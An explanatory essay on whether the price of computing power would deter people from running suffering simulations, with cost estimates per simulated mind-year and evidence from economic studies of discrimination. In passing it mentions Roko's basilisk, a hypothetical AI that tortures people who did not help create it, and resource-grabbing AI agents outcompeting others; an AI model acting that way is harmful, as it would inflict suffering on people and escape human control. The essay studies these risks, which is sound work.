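# Does the cost of computing deter simulated cruelty?

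## What is the argument that cruelty wastes computing power?

Computers may one day run minds, such as detailed copies of human brains, simulated animals, or artificial agents with experiences of their own. Whoever owned the computers could make very many of these minds suffer at once, whether for pleasure, for revenge or out of religious belief. Writers on the long-term future count this among the *s-risks* (suffering risks), which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has existed on Earth.

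One reason for hope is that computing power costs money. A machine used for cruelty can't do anything useful in the meantime, so competing actors ought to have better uses for it. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* briefly makes a related argument that most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future towards goals other than more suffering, which is one general reason to think s-risks are very improbable.

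All of this assumes that computed minds can suffer. Some theories of consciousness allow this, at least for minds with the right architecture, but DiGiovanni notes that the position is philosophically controversial. If computed minds can't suffer, a computer that runs a "tortured" character harms nobody. If they can, some computations are *suffering simulations*, which contain a being that really suffers, unlike a video game in which a fictional villain screams.

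### Compute and what it costs

*Compute* is short for computing power, and can be measured in operations (such as single additions or multiplications) or in hours on a given machine. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that new hardware lowers the price of compute over time, while better algorithms get more out of each unit. Any protection that depends on that price may therefore weaken over the years.

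Two of the things economists mean by "cost" matter here. If a baker with one oven spends an evening baking a cake for a friend instead of bread that would bring in £200, the *opportunity cost* of the cake is £200, the value of the best alternative use of the oven. If the bread is already in the oven and one shelf is empty, the baker can add the cake without giving up any bread, and the *marginal cost* of the cake is the little extra gas it takes to bake.

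Computing works the same way. Imagine a firm that rents out processors at $3 an hour, each using 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour (the prices are invented). If the owner takes one processor away from a customer for ten hours to run a private simulation, he loses $30 in rent. If the processor had been idle, he would have lost only $1 in electricity, which is the marginal cost of running one more simulation on hardware that already exists. The claim that cruelty is wasteful rests almost entirely on the lost rent, so it is much weaker when the owner has spare machines.

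### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows. Each step depends on a question that one can at least partly investigate.

1. **Compute is scarce.** Actors could use more of it than they have. How much this deters anyone depends on what a suffering mind would cost to run. If a *mind-year* (one simulated mind run for one year of its own experience) cost less than a cup of coffee, scarcity would stop hardly anybody.
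2. **Compute has profitable uses.** Whoever spends it on something else gives up income. The doubt here concerns the rich, who may forgo a good deal of income without noticing.
3. **Gratuitous suffering earns nothing.** The question is whether cruelty sometimes pays for itself after all, for example as a threat or as a display of power.
4. **Actors who waste compute lose ground to those who do not.** This depends on how fierce the competition is, and on how long it lasts.
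5. **So little compute will go to gratuitous suffering.** For this to follow, people who want to be cruel must also respond to cost. Whether they do is a matter of evidence: do people pay to hurt others, do they do it more when it is cheap, and do ideology and revenge make them ignore the price?

The claim that gratuitous suffering earns nothing is close to true by definition. *Gratuitous suffering* is suffering that serves no goal of the actor who causes it, beyond the wish that it occur. If it brought in money or power that the actor was after, it would not be gratuitous. This leaves open how much of the cruelty in the world is gratuitous in this sense.

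Even if cruelty uses little compute, it could still cause a lot of suffering. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish minds that serve as tools from minds designed for extreme happiness or extreme misery. A tool is designed to get a job done, and whatever it feels is a side effect. A mind designed for misery would suffer far more per unit of resources, so a tiny share of a very large stock of compute could hold an enormous amount of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are still fairly optimistic, because they expect future agents to put many more resources into happy minds than into miserable ones. But that prediction is about what agents will want, so it would hold just as well if compute were free.

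### What the argument leaves out

The argument does not cover two other kinds of suffering. The first is *instrumental cruelty*, in which an actor deliberately causes suffering as a means to an end, such as deterring an enemy or extorting a payment. The compute is then an investment, because the actor expects something in return. The second is suffering that nobody wants but that is tolerated as a by-product of useful work from which somebody profits.

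The standard classification of s-risks cuts across these lines. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts them by mechanism:

- *Incidental* s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some goal happens to produce a lot of suffering. The agents responsible are indifferent to it, or would prefer to avoid it but will not bear the expense.
- *Agential* s-risks arise when an agent actively and intentionally wants to cause harm. Sadism, hatred of an outgroup and the desire for vengeance belong here, and so do threats that the parties to a conflict make to force each other to yield.
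- *Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. Baumann's example is the suffering of wild animals, if it turned out to be common on many planets. He finds this class less worrying than the other two, partly because there is no sign of life elsewhere.

The cost argument covers only part of the agential class.

| Case | Baumann's class | Does the wish for profit discourage it? |
|---|---|---|
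| A sadist torments a simulated mind | Agential | Yes, since it earns nothing |
| A ruler runs a simulated hell for sinners | Agential | Yes, if the ruler wants only that they suffer |
| One side in a conflict threatens mass suffering | Agential | No, if the threat is likely to work |
| A firm uses minds that suffer because they work well | Incidental | No, the suffering comes with the profit |
| A studio sells violent simulations whose characters can feel | Incidental | No, as long as customers pay |
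| Wild animals suffer on distant planets | Natural | It has no bearing, since nobody runs them |

The studio is hard to classify. Its customers may enjoy the spectacle without thinking about whether the characters feel anything, as a spectator at a bullfight may admire the matador and lack empathy for the bull. In that case the suffering is a by-product, which is how Baumann classes it. But some customers might pay extra for the assurance that the pain is real. They would be sadists, and the studio would earn money from their sadism. Premise 3 would then be true of those customers but false of the studio.

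When suffering is a by-product, the profit motive can increase it rather than deter it. Factory farming is the obvious precedent, because it makes animals suffer without anyone having to want that. According to Baumann, the most economically efficient way to meet the demand for cheap animal products happens to entail miserable conditions for the animals. DiGiovanni cites at least 10 billion land animals killed for meat each year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020.

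The computing versions are speculative, but they have the same structure. Baumann suggests that learning might be more efficient with negative reward signals, since evolution uses pain. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, imagines useful algorithms that resemble the pain programs in our brains closely enough to suffer, and that run at enormous scale because "profit and power may take precedence over pity". DiGiovanni adds detailed simulations for research and forecasting. A civilisation that wanted to predict how other civilisations behave might simulate the evolution of life from the start, and might leave in the creatures' suffering to keep the simulation accurate or to save effort.

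How bad this gets depends on how easy it is to build digital workers that do the same job with little or no suffering, which DiGiovanni leaves open. If it is very easy, an s-risk from this source is unlikely by default. If it is hard, some actors may not have a strong enough incentive to do it. Suppose a mind that suffers finishes a task in ten machine-hours and a contented one needs eleven. The extra hour earns nothing, and a firm that uses the suffering mind saves about nine per cent of the compute. By the reasoning of premise 4, the kinder firm is wasting compute. So the same competition that is supposed to guard against sadists may make incidental suffering worse.

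### Sadism and spite

In this argument, *sadism* means a preference for others to suffer, for its own sake. The preference may be unconditional or depend on circumstances, such as whether the person believes the victim deserves it. This definition is broader than ordinary usage and most psychologists' definitions, and it does not require pleasure. For example, someone may want a murderer to suffer well beyond what would deter other murderers, and feel grimly satisfied that justice has been done, or feel nothing much.

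Under the wide definition, simulations of gratuitous suffering have more potential customers. According to DiGiovanni, few people have a preference for suffering in general, but many have the intuition that those who break fundamental moral or social norms deserve to suffer more than rehabilitation or deterrence would require. *Retributivism* turns this intuition into the principle that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. A retributivist who paid to run a digital hell would gain nothing beyond the suffering itself, so the suffering would be gratuitous in the technical sense, though the retributivist would object to the word.

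A *spiteful* agent is motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. Unlike a sadist, who cares what the victim feels, a spiteful agent may be content if the victim never finds out. Breaking a promise to a dead enemy can be spiteful even though it causes the enemy no suffering. Spite and sadism often go together, as when someone ruins a neighbour's garden to watch him discover it.

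A purely spiteful actor usually has no reason to create a new mind just to make it miserable, because it already has an enemy whose plans it can wreck, possibly without running any simulation. The exception is when the enemy cares deeply that no suffering simulations exist. The actor can then frustrate the enemy by running one, which harms simulated minds that have no part in the conflict.

### Two versions of the argument

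The premises contain two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that a sensible actor won't use compute for cruelty, because better uses exist. The second is that selection works against cruelty even if some actors choose it, because they will fall behind those who reinvest their compute.

The argument from choice works well against actors who do not want suffering for its own sake. Commenters on the forum Less Wrong used it against *Roko's basilisk*, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who did not help to create it. They objected that the AI, once it existed, would see the torture as a waste of resources.

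The argument fails against a sadist, because computing power spent on cruelty is not wasted for someone who values the suffering itself. Suppose a sadist owns the processor from the earlier example, turns down the $30, and runs a cruel simulation overnight. This is not irrational, because the sadist has in effect bought the simulation for $30, as other people buy concert tickets that earn them nothing. Opportunity cost depends on what the actor values, and for the sadist, renting out the machine would mean giving up a night of cruelty.

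The argument from choice therefore depends heavily on the assumption that few actors want suffering in the first place, which people tend to dispute. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, one commenter suggests that people think such outcomes unlikely because no powerful intelligence is aiming for them. Another sees no realistic way for an AI to be motivated to produce suffering, but thinks human sadists will likely torment AIs "just for fun", with victims that run extremely fast and in parallel. Neither appeals to price. Price still matters to sadists, though this is a much weaker claim than that cruelty is a waste. Someone with a mild taste for cruelty might refuse to pay $30 for it but happily pay $1.

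The argument from selection can hold even if some agents want to be cruel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss a similar argument, the fear that Darwinian competition will in the long run remove all *other-regarding preferences* (preferences about the world that an agent holds even where the agent is not affected) and leave only the drive for power. They hope to keep altruism, but their definition also includes sadistic and hateful preferences, so a process that removed altruism should remove those too.

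Unfortunately, the replies also carry over. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose reply Brauner and Grosse-Holz report, argues that selection favours patience rather than selfishness, because an agent with long-term aims will first gather power, which is useful for almost any aim, and act on its values later. Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), illustrates the same idea with a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants nothing but paperclips. They can compete in the same way and differ only at the end, when each uses the resources it has gathered. A sadist could also gather resources first and be cruel later. Selection only removes those who spend on cruelty during the competition, and how fast it does so depends on how much they spend and how quickly their rivals grow.

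Patience may not always be enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also report a doubt that very patient agents would have a strategic advantage over corporations and governments that plan for the medium term. Carlsmith worries about "locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and which might outcompete anyone who saves resources for another purpose. He remarks in passing that sadists "are not necessarily competitive", and they might well lose to locusts, but so might everyone else who is saving for something, including the people who would have stopped the sadists. He also allows that the most competitive strategy could itself involve a great deal of suffering or exploitation, in which case competition would eliminate the sadists without ending the suffering.

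## What would it cost to simulate a suffering mind?

Nobody has built a computed mind, but a first estimate of what one would cost to run takes one line of arithmetic:

*cost of a mind-year = 8,766 hours × hourly price of the machine × (operations per second the mind needs ÷ operations per second the machine delivers)*

A year has 8,766 hours. The fraction in brackets is the number of machines the mind occupies. It can be less than one, because a fast machine can run several small minds at the same time.

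Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI, performs at most roughly 10^15 (a million billion) simple operations per second. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the rent on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. By mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.50 an hour, a mind that needs 10^15 operations per second would cost about $22,000 a year to run if the program used the chip fully, and about $55,000 if it used only 40 per cent of the chip's capacity.

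### How many operations a mind needs

The number of operations is by far the least certain input. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods to estimate how much computing would be enough to do what a human brain does. The method he trusts most starts from the brain's mechanisms. As a rough illustration, suppose that 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) each pass on one signal a second, and that a computer needs ten operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. The total is 10^15 operations per second.

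Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's task performance, and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. He also looks for an upper limit in physics, since erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain uses little. He thinks it unlikely (under 10 per cent) that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

| Operations per second | Rented chips at $2.50 an hour | Electricity alone, on idle chips the actor already owns |
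|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $220 a year | $9 a year |
| 10^15 | $22,000 a year | $880 a year |
| 10^17 | $2.2 million a year | $88,000 a year |
| 10^21 | $22 billion a year | $880 million a year |

A mind-year costs 10,000 times more at 10^17 than at 10^13, so disagreements over chip rental prices are minor by comparison. In the cheapest cell of the table, a mind-year costs about as much as two cups of coffee. At 10^17 on rented chips, only the rich could afford one.

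These are estimates of the computing power needed to perform tasks, and nobody knows how that relates to suffering. A mind could presumably suffer without being able to do algebra, so it would be cheaper to simulate than the table suggests. But if suffering depends on biological details that don't affect task performance, simulating it would cost more. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

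*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) does not narrow the range much. It covers *emulations*, models that reproduce a brain's internal causal workings and not just its outputs, but it does not address consciousness. It leaves open which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Copying the neurons and their connections might be enough, or the emulation might have to include individual molecules.

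A single GPU can now reportedly simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system, and large clusters have run simulations nearly as large as a human brain, though with simplified biology. If insects can suffer, and the single-GPU simulation is detailed enough to suffer too, then simulating a year of an insect's mind already costs no more than renting one GPU.

### Memory, and the cost of building the mind

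The formula covers only arithmetic, but simulating a brain also takes memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses. He did not have that much memory, so his program recomputed the brain's anatomy at every time step.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a brain with 10^14 synapses would fill 1,250 chips even at one byte per synapse, a hundredth of Izhikevich's total. Renting them costs about $27 million a year, although one chip could do the arithmetic. Slower memory is much cheaper, but the mind might then run far below normal speed. Alternatively, the 1,250 chips could run many copies of one mind from the same stored connections, so tormenting a thousand identical minds might cost much less per victim than tormenting one. This works only while the copies learn nothing, because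 learning changes the connections and each copy would then need its own set.

Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the speed at which chips exchange data as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power. Chip rental prices are consistent with this. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but has more and faster memory. On 28 November 2026, it rented for $6.88 an hour, compared with $2.95 for the H100, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

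Somebody also has to build the mind, and if it is to be a copy of a real brain, the first step is to scan one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the best electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. Microscope time costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, so imaging one mouse brain would cost between $700 million and $3.5 billion. Each neuron must then be traced through the images. In recent work on zebrafish larvae, this cost roughly $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm mapped. Tracing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a small fish. Even a perfect wiring diagram would not reveal how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, and nobody yet knows how to infer that from structure alone.

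Nobody can yet build a simulated mind, and at present this is a much better protection than the price of compute. But development is a fixed cost, which somebody has to pay only once. If a medical institute spent billions on an emulation for drug research and a file containing it leaked, anyone who downloaded the file would pay only the cost of running it.

### When idle chips are free

An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1 kilowatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $880, which is 4 per cent of the rent. If the chip would otherwise be idle, this is the yearly marginal cost of simulating a mind that needs 10^15 operations per second.

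An unused chip is free in this sense only if its owner has no other work to run on it and cannot sell the time to anyone else. That other work includes jobs the owner could move from a busier time. For example, a firm whose chips are idle on Sunday can often use them to run Monday's jobs.

Resale has become easier. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters who divide up their clusters and sublet them. Providers also sell *spot* capacity, which is cheap because they can take it back at any moment. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide published by the compute marketplace Akash, puts most single H100s at $2 to $7 an hour on demand, with spot capacity sometimes under $2. If an owner could get $1.50 for a spare hour that uses 10 cents of electricity, spending that hour on simulated cruelty would cost them $1.50, made up of $1.40 in lost profit and 10 cents for electricity. That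 is less than the full rent, but fifteen times the cost of electricity alone.

In November 2026, the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, which left data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare machines they had expected to rent to Chinese customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* quotes Ronit Jain as saying that these firms were trying to broker their spare capacity into the US. Jain's start-up, Liquid Compute, is building an exchange for computing capacity. According to its index, the rent for Nvidia's newer B300 chip fell from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The sudden glut therefore lowered the price by only 7 per cent, and renting the chips still cost nearly as much as before. Jain has an interest in describing a lively resale market, but the modest fall in price fits his account.

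Still, not every idle chip could earn the posted rent of $2.50. According to SemiAnalysis, providers of on-demand chips usually keep their prices fixed for long periods, while the share of chips in use goes up and down. Suppose a provider has 100 chips at $2.50 and customers for 70. The other 30 earn nothing, and an employee who runs a private simulation on one of them costs the firm only electricity. The firm could cut its price to rent out the idle chips, but then it might have to charge its existing customers less too.

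Reselling spare computing time is least practical for small or secretive owners. Few people would bother to rent out a home computer for the eight hours they are asleep, and a government may refuse to let strangers use its machines. Such owners can run a mind in the gaps between other jobs, because the mind does not have to run continuously. If it gets one hour of computing in ten, a year of its experience takes ten calendar years but contains just as much suffering.

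Buying a chip does not remove the cost either. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from another company that rents out chips, gives a price of $25,000 to $35,000 for a single H100 without a server. A $30,000 chip costs as much as about 16 months of rent at $2.50 an hour. After the purchase, the cost of using the machine each night is still what someone else would pay for it.

### Prices in 2026 and in the long run

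Computing became more expensive in 2026, which favours the deterrence argument. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by almost 40 per cent in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips of all types were sold out, and reported that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. The firm attributes this to several shortages. Contract prices for some kinds of memory were approaching four to five times their level of a year earlier, which made servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. Gas turbines, which power some of these sites, had also become more expensive.

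Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that by October even the six-year-old A100 chip cost more to rent than in January. This matters because old hardware would otherwise be the obvious choice for a hobbyist who wanted to simulate cruelty for pleasure.

At $1.70 an hour, a mind-year at 10^15 operations per second costs about $15,000. At the $2.95 that EconoTimes reported for late November, it costs about $26,000, though the two prices come from different measures. The price rose because other people found more profitable uses for the chips. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could climb much further before customers give up. SemiAnalysis helps clients find chips to rent, so it is not a neutral observer. By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip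 Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was describing a sudden oversupply.

The price per operation falls over longer periods. In 2020 Carlsmith listed the V100, an earlier Nvidia chip, at about 10^14 operations per second for about $10,000. An H100 at $30,000 delivers ten times as many operations for three times the money, so the cost per operation has fallen to about 30 per cent of its level six years earlier, or by roughly 18 per cent a year. If that decline continued, the $22,000 mind-year would cost $220 after about 23 years, or sooner if algorithms improved. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and the shortage probably inflates the H100's price. But even a much slower decline would eventually make a mind-year affordable on an ordinary hobby budget. Whether more people would then buy one depends on how demand for cruelty responds to price.

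### A thousand years in eight and a half hours

People who imagine digital punishment sometimes expect speed to make it cheap. Roache wrote the blog post *Enhanced punishment* about a couple who had just received life sentences for murdering a four-year-old boy. She asked how technology might make such sentences more severe. One of her ideas was to upload a convict's mind to a computer and run it a million times faster, so that the convict would serve a 1,000-year sentence in about eight and a half hours. She thought this would be "much cheaper for the taxpayer" than keeping a body alive in prison for that long.

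Roache later added that she does not advocate the punishments she described. She also seriously doubted that uploading would ever be practical as a punishment, because scanning a brain might kill the convict or merely create a copy, which would then serve someone else's sentence.

An uploaded prisoner needs no cell, food or doctor, and running the upload faster also avoids centuries of guarding. The extra speed does not lower the computing cost, because the number of operations stays the same. At normal speed, a mind that needs 10^15 operations per second occupies one H100 for 1,000 years, at a cost of about $22 million. At a million times normal speed, it needs 10^21 operations per second, or a million chips for just under nine hours, which also costs about $22 million. Whether uploading is cheaper than prison depends on how many operations per second the brain is estimated to need. If a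 prison place costs $60,000 a year (an invented figure), 1,000 years cost $60 million, so the upload is cheaper at 10^15 operations per second. At 10^17, the upload costs $2.2 billion and prison is cheaper.

In practice, running a simulated mind faster would probably cost more. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to signal to each other. At a million times normal speed, the computer would have a billionth of a second for the same step, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. A million chips fill a very large building, so they could not exchange signals fast enough. A fast simulation would need hardware far more compact than anything on the market, while a slow one could use whatever is cheapest.

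One reader of Roache's post thought it unlikely that anyone would spend a scarce or sought-after resource on retribution. He was discussing another of her ideas, drugs that extend a prisoner's life, but Roache's reply applies equally to compute. She replied that we already do this, because prisons run on public money, which is limited too. Scarcity forces a society to decide how much punishment to fund, and so far every society has chosen to fund some.

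### Minds designed to suffer

All these figures assume a human mind, or something like it. A human brain is an inefficient way to produce suffering, because most of its activity serves other purposes. In the blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman imagined hardware running software with only the features that produce the most pain per unit of energy. He called it *dolorium*. Its counterpart for pleasure is *hedonium*. Energy is a natural measure because an owner of idle chips has to pay only for electricity.

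Shulman asks whether a joule produces as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium, and by default he expects that it does. Both experiences seem to involve conscious reflection, memory and decisions, so they should place similar demands on the hardware. The worst pains of animals do seem stronger than their best pleasures, which Shulman attributes to evolution. An animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it can gain from a single mating, so it makes sense for injury to be more painful than mating is pleasurable. That reason does not apply to minds designed to feel only pleasure or only pain.

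In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that pain is easier to produce than pleasure, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy and stimulating a nerve can be enough to cause terrible pain. Shulman answered that these facts also come from evolution. Damage tends to occur in one spot and is easier to detect than good things are to recognise, so animals evolved a direct connection from certain nerves to pain, but an artificial mind need not have the same connections.

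Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question means anything yet. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One could call the units "fearons" and "pridons", but nobody could say how much fear makes one fearon. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that a subject can notice. Knutsson replies that building a machine to accumulate such differences might seem like cheating, because the machine need not suffer especially badly. He adds that even if a joule could produce as much pleasure as pain, hardware and software for pain might be cheaper or easier to create.

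Only that last point bears on cost. Whether pleasure is equally cheap to simulate matters a great deal to someone who wants to know if a large future would be good on balance, but very little to someone deciding whether they can afford to simulate suffering.

Knutsson's main objection is also a problem for any claim about the cost "per unit of suffering". But one can compare the cost of two programs without a unit if the experience is the same in both. Suppose an emulated human goes through a terrible hour on a full H100, and a smaller program, with no eyesight, language or muscle control, goes through an hour that feels exactly as bad on a hundredth of the chip. The second hour costs a hundredth as much, whatever the right unit is.

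A designer could also make the program suffer for more of the time. An emulated human would sleep, get distracted and perhaps grow used to its situation, so it might suffer badly for only a tenth of the year. If the smaller program suffered all the time, a full year of bad suffering would cost about $220 instead of $220,000. Both fractions are invented, and there must be a limit to what a designer can remove. If pain needs memory and reflection, as Shulman assumes, a program without them might feel nothing.

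Cheap dolorium would suit only a buyer who cares about the amount of suffering, and many people who might pay for simulated suffering want something more specific. Someone seeking revenge wants a particular victim, or at least a convincing copy. A retributivist wants the guilty to suffer, and a newly written program has done nothing wrong. Even an ordinary sadist may want a victim with a face, a voice and an understanding of what is happening, which would require the operations that the designer removed to cut the cost.

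## Would competition drive out actors who pay for cruelty?

Nobody has observed how actors who pay for simulated cruelty fare under competition, so the evidence has to come from other tastes that cost money. Economists have studied one of these, employers' racial prejudice, for decades. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker described a prejudiced employer as someone who acts as if he would pay, or give up income, to avoid certain people. If he does give up income, rivals without the prejudice have an advantage over him. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive" (quoted in Pager 2016, *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*).

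A sadist who uses processors that he could rent to customers also gives up income to satisfy a taste. If Becker and Arrow are right about employers, competition might drive sadists out of the market too.

### How a market can punish prejudice

In a hypothetical town, most employers dislike hiring black workers. Low demand pushes black workers' wages down to $17 an hour, while equally productive white workers earn $20. A firm that employs 50 white workers for 2,000 hours each then pays $300,000 a year more than it needs to. A new firm without the prejudice hires black workers, undercuts the old firms and expands. Other new firms do the same, and they bid up black workers' wages until the gap closes.

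Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov (2014) stress in *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America* that Becker expected new firms to weaken the effect of prejudice on wages, but not the prejudice itself. Once wages are equal, an employer who hires only white workers no longer pays extra to do so, and competition stops hurting him.

Competition can drive out actors who pay for cruelty only if newcomers can enter the market. Black (1999) explains in *Competition and Discrimination* that firms can discriminate where they face little competition, and that more foreign trade should make discrimination harder.

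Competition also drives out wasteful firms only if their owners cannot accept a lower return. A firm that barely covers its costs has no money to waste, and the shareholders of a wasteful listed company can sell to a buyer who will end the waste. But a family that owns a profitable firm outright can go on earning 6 per cent, where others earn 8, for as long as it likes.

### What happened to employers who discriminated

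In 2004, Pager and her colleagues sent teams of young men to apply for jobs at 170 businesses in New York. Each team had a white, a Latino and a black applicant with equivalent fictitious résumés. White applicants got a callback or an offer 31 per cent of the time, Latinos 25 per cent and black applicants 15 per cent.

Six years later, after the financial crisis had closed a record number of businesses, Pager found 139 of the employers in a commercial database. Of those that had discriminated against the black applicant, 36 per cent had closed, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. The difference hardly changed when she allowed for the firms' size, sales and industry.

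The sample is small. About 12 of the 33 firms that discriminated closed, compared with 18 of the other 106. Pager also doesn't claim that discrimination caused the closures. Managers who hire on a "gut feeling" may also invest on one, and the bad investments may be what bankrupts them. A sadist who ran the rest of his business carefully would not make those investments. Nearly two-thirds of the firms that discriminated were still open in 2010.

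Another study found a result similar to Pager's. IndustryWeek's *Companies That Discriminate Fail (Eventually)* describes a 2014 finding by the economists Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner that companies with fewer female employees than their industry's average tend to have lower survival rates.

Changes in banking law are a better test of cause and effect, because they increased competition for reasons that had little to do with prejudice. Until the 1970s, American states restricted where banks could open branches, which protected local banks from competitors. The states then lifted these rules one by one. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent afterwards and women's by only 3 per cent. Apparently the protected banks had shared their extra profits mainly with men.

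Levine and colleagues looked at the rest of the economy, where better banks made it easier to start new firms. They estimated racial bias in each state by comparing the number of interracial marriages in 1970 with the number expected from the population. In the more biased half of the states, deregulation removed about a third of the racial wage gap within five years. In the other half, black workers' relative wages did not rise, although new firms appeared there too. This fits Becker's theory that competition can remove only the part of the gap that comes from prejudice. Black workers also gained relative to white workers in the same industry and occupation, so moves into better jobs do not fully explain the result.

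The evidence on women is harder to interpret. Bidner and Sand (2016) point out that when deregulation lowers wages in trucking, men in retail lose a well-paid alternative, while women lose much less because few drive trucks. The pay gap in retail could then narrow even if no prejudiced employer suffered.

Meanwhile, discrimination in hiring has continued. *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring*, by Quillian, Pager and colleagues, combined 24 American experiments carried out since 1989. White applicants received on average 36 per cent more callbacks than African Americans, with no change over time. Lincoln Quillian and John Lee then analysed 90 studies from six Western countries, dating from 1969 to 2019, and found that hiring discrimination had not changed on average across the six countries (Northwestern University, *Racial discrimination in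 hiring remains a persistent problem*, 2023).

Economists have several explanations for this. Employers lack information about applicants, and replacing staff is expensive. Some employers may also use race as a rough guide to productivity, which is unjust but need not cost them money. Others may have prejudiced customers, which makes discrimination profitable, just as real pain would be profitable for a studio whose customers would pay extra for it.

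Together, the studies suggest that competition penalises a costly prejudice, but slowly and incompletely. After fifty years, the prejudice persists in some of the world's most competitive economies.

### Why cruelty might be harder to remove

Competition should be even less effective against cruelty, for two reasons.

The only competitive advantage of not simulating cruelty is the money saved. In Becker's account of prejudice, the more employers refuse to hire black workers, the lower those workers' wages fall and the more an unprejudiced rival can earn by hiring them. If half the owners of data centres ran suffering simulations at night, the other half would gain no cheap supply of anything, and might even pay more for chips because the sadists would be buying them too.

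The other reason is that cruelty need not take place inside a business. An employer who discriminates does so in production, which raises his costs and affects the price he can offer. But a sadist can run an efficient firm, pay himself a salary, and use it to rent a processor at home. His cruelty is personal consumption, as a sailing boat would be for another owner, so his customers and competitors would notice nothing.

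Competition between firms does not affect this kind of spending. But over a long period the spending could still make a difference, because the sadist's fortune grows more slowly than it would if the money were invested.

### How quickly a spender falls behind

Suppose two actors start with equal wealth and earn the same rate of return, *r*. One of them reinvests everything, so after *t* years its wealth has grown by a factor *M* = e^(*rt*). The other spends a share *c* of its returns on cruelty and reinvests the rest. Its wealth grows at the rate (1 − *c*)*r*, and so by a factor of *M*^(1−*c*). Dividing the second factor by the first gives the spender's size relative to its rival:

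*relative size = M^(−c)*

| Share of returns spent on cruelty | Relative size when the rival has grown 1,000-fold | Relative size when the rival has grown 10^30-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

At 3 per cent a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes about 230 years and a 10^30-fold increase takes about 2,300. The larger increase is an extreme case. If humanity's energy use grew that much, it would roughly equal the light output of a million galaxies.

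An actor who spends a fraction *c* on cruelty falls to half its rival's size after the rival has doubled 1/*c* times. That takes 10 doublings if the actor spends 10 per cent, 100 if it spends 1 per cent, and 10,000 if it spends 0.01 per cent. No physical economy could complete 10,000 doublings, so selection has little effect on actors who spend only a small share on cruelty, though it removes those who spend a large one.

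A rich actor could pay to run a simulated mind by wasting a very small share of their income. If a fortune returns $10 million a year, 0.01 per cent of that return is $1,000. This would cover the $880 of electricity needed to run one mind for a year on an idle chip, assuming a mind needs 10^15 operations per second.

An actor can also lose ground to a rival while still growing. In the extreme case, the actor who spends 10 per cent on cruelty ends up with a thousandth of its rival's wealth, but 10^27 times its own starting wealth. Its spending on cruelty has grown by the same factor. The number of victims falls only if the rival uses its greater wealth to take the spender's machines or force the spender to stop.

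An actor with a weaker taste for cruelty can do more harm in the long run than one with a stronger taste. At the end of the extreme case, the actors who spend 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent each have a yearly outlay on cruelty equal to about 0.01 per cent of the rival's returns. The outlay of the actor who spends 1 per cent is about fifty times larger, because this actor spends a noticeable share and is still half its rival's size. The most harmful share is 1/ln *M*, which is about 1.4 per cent here.

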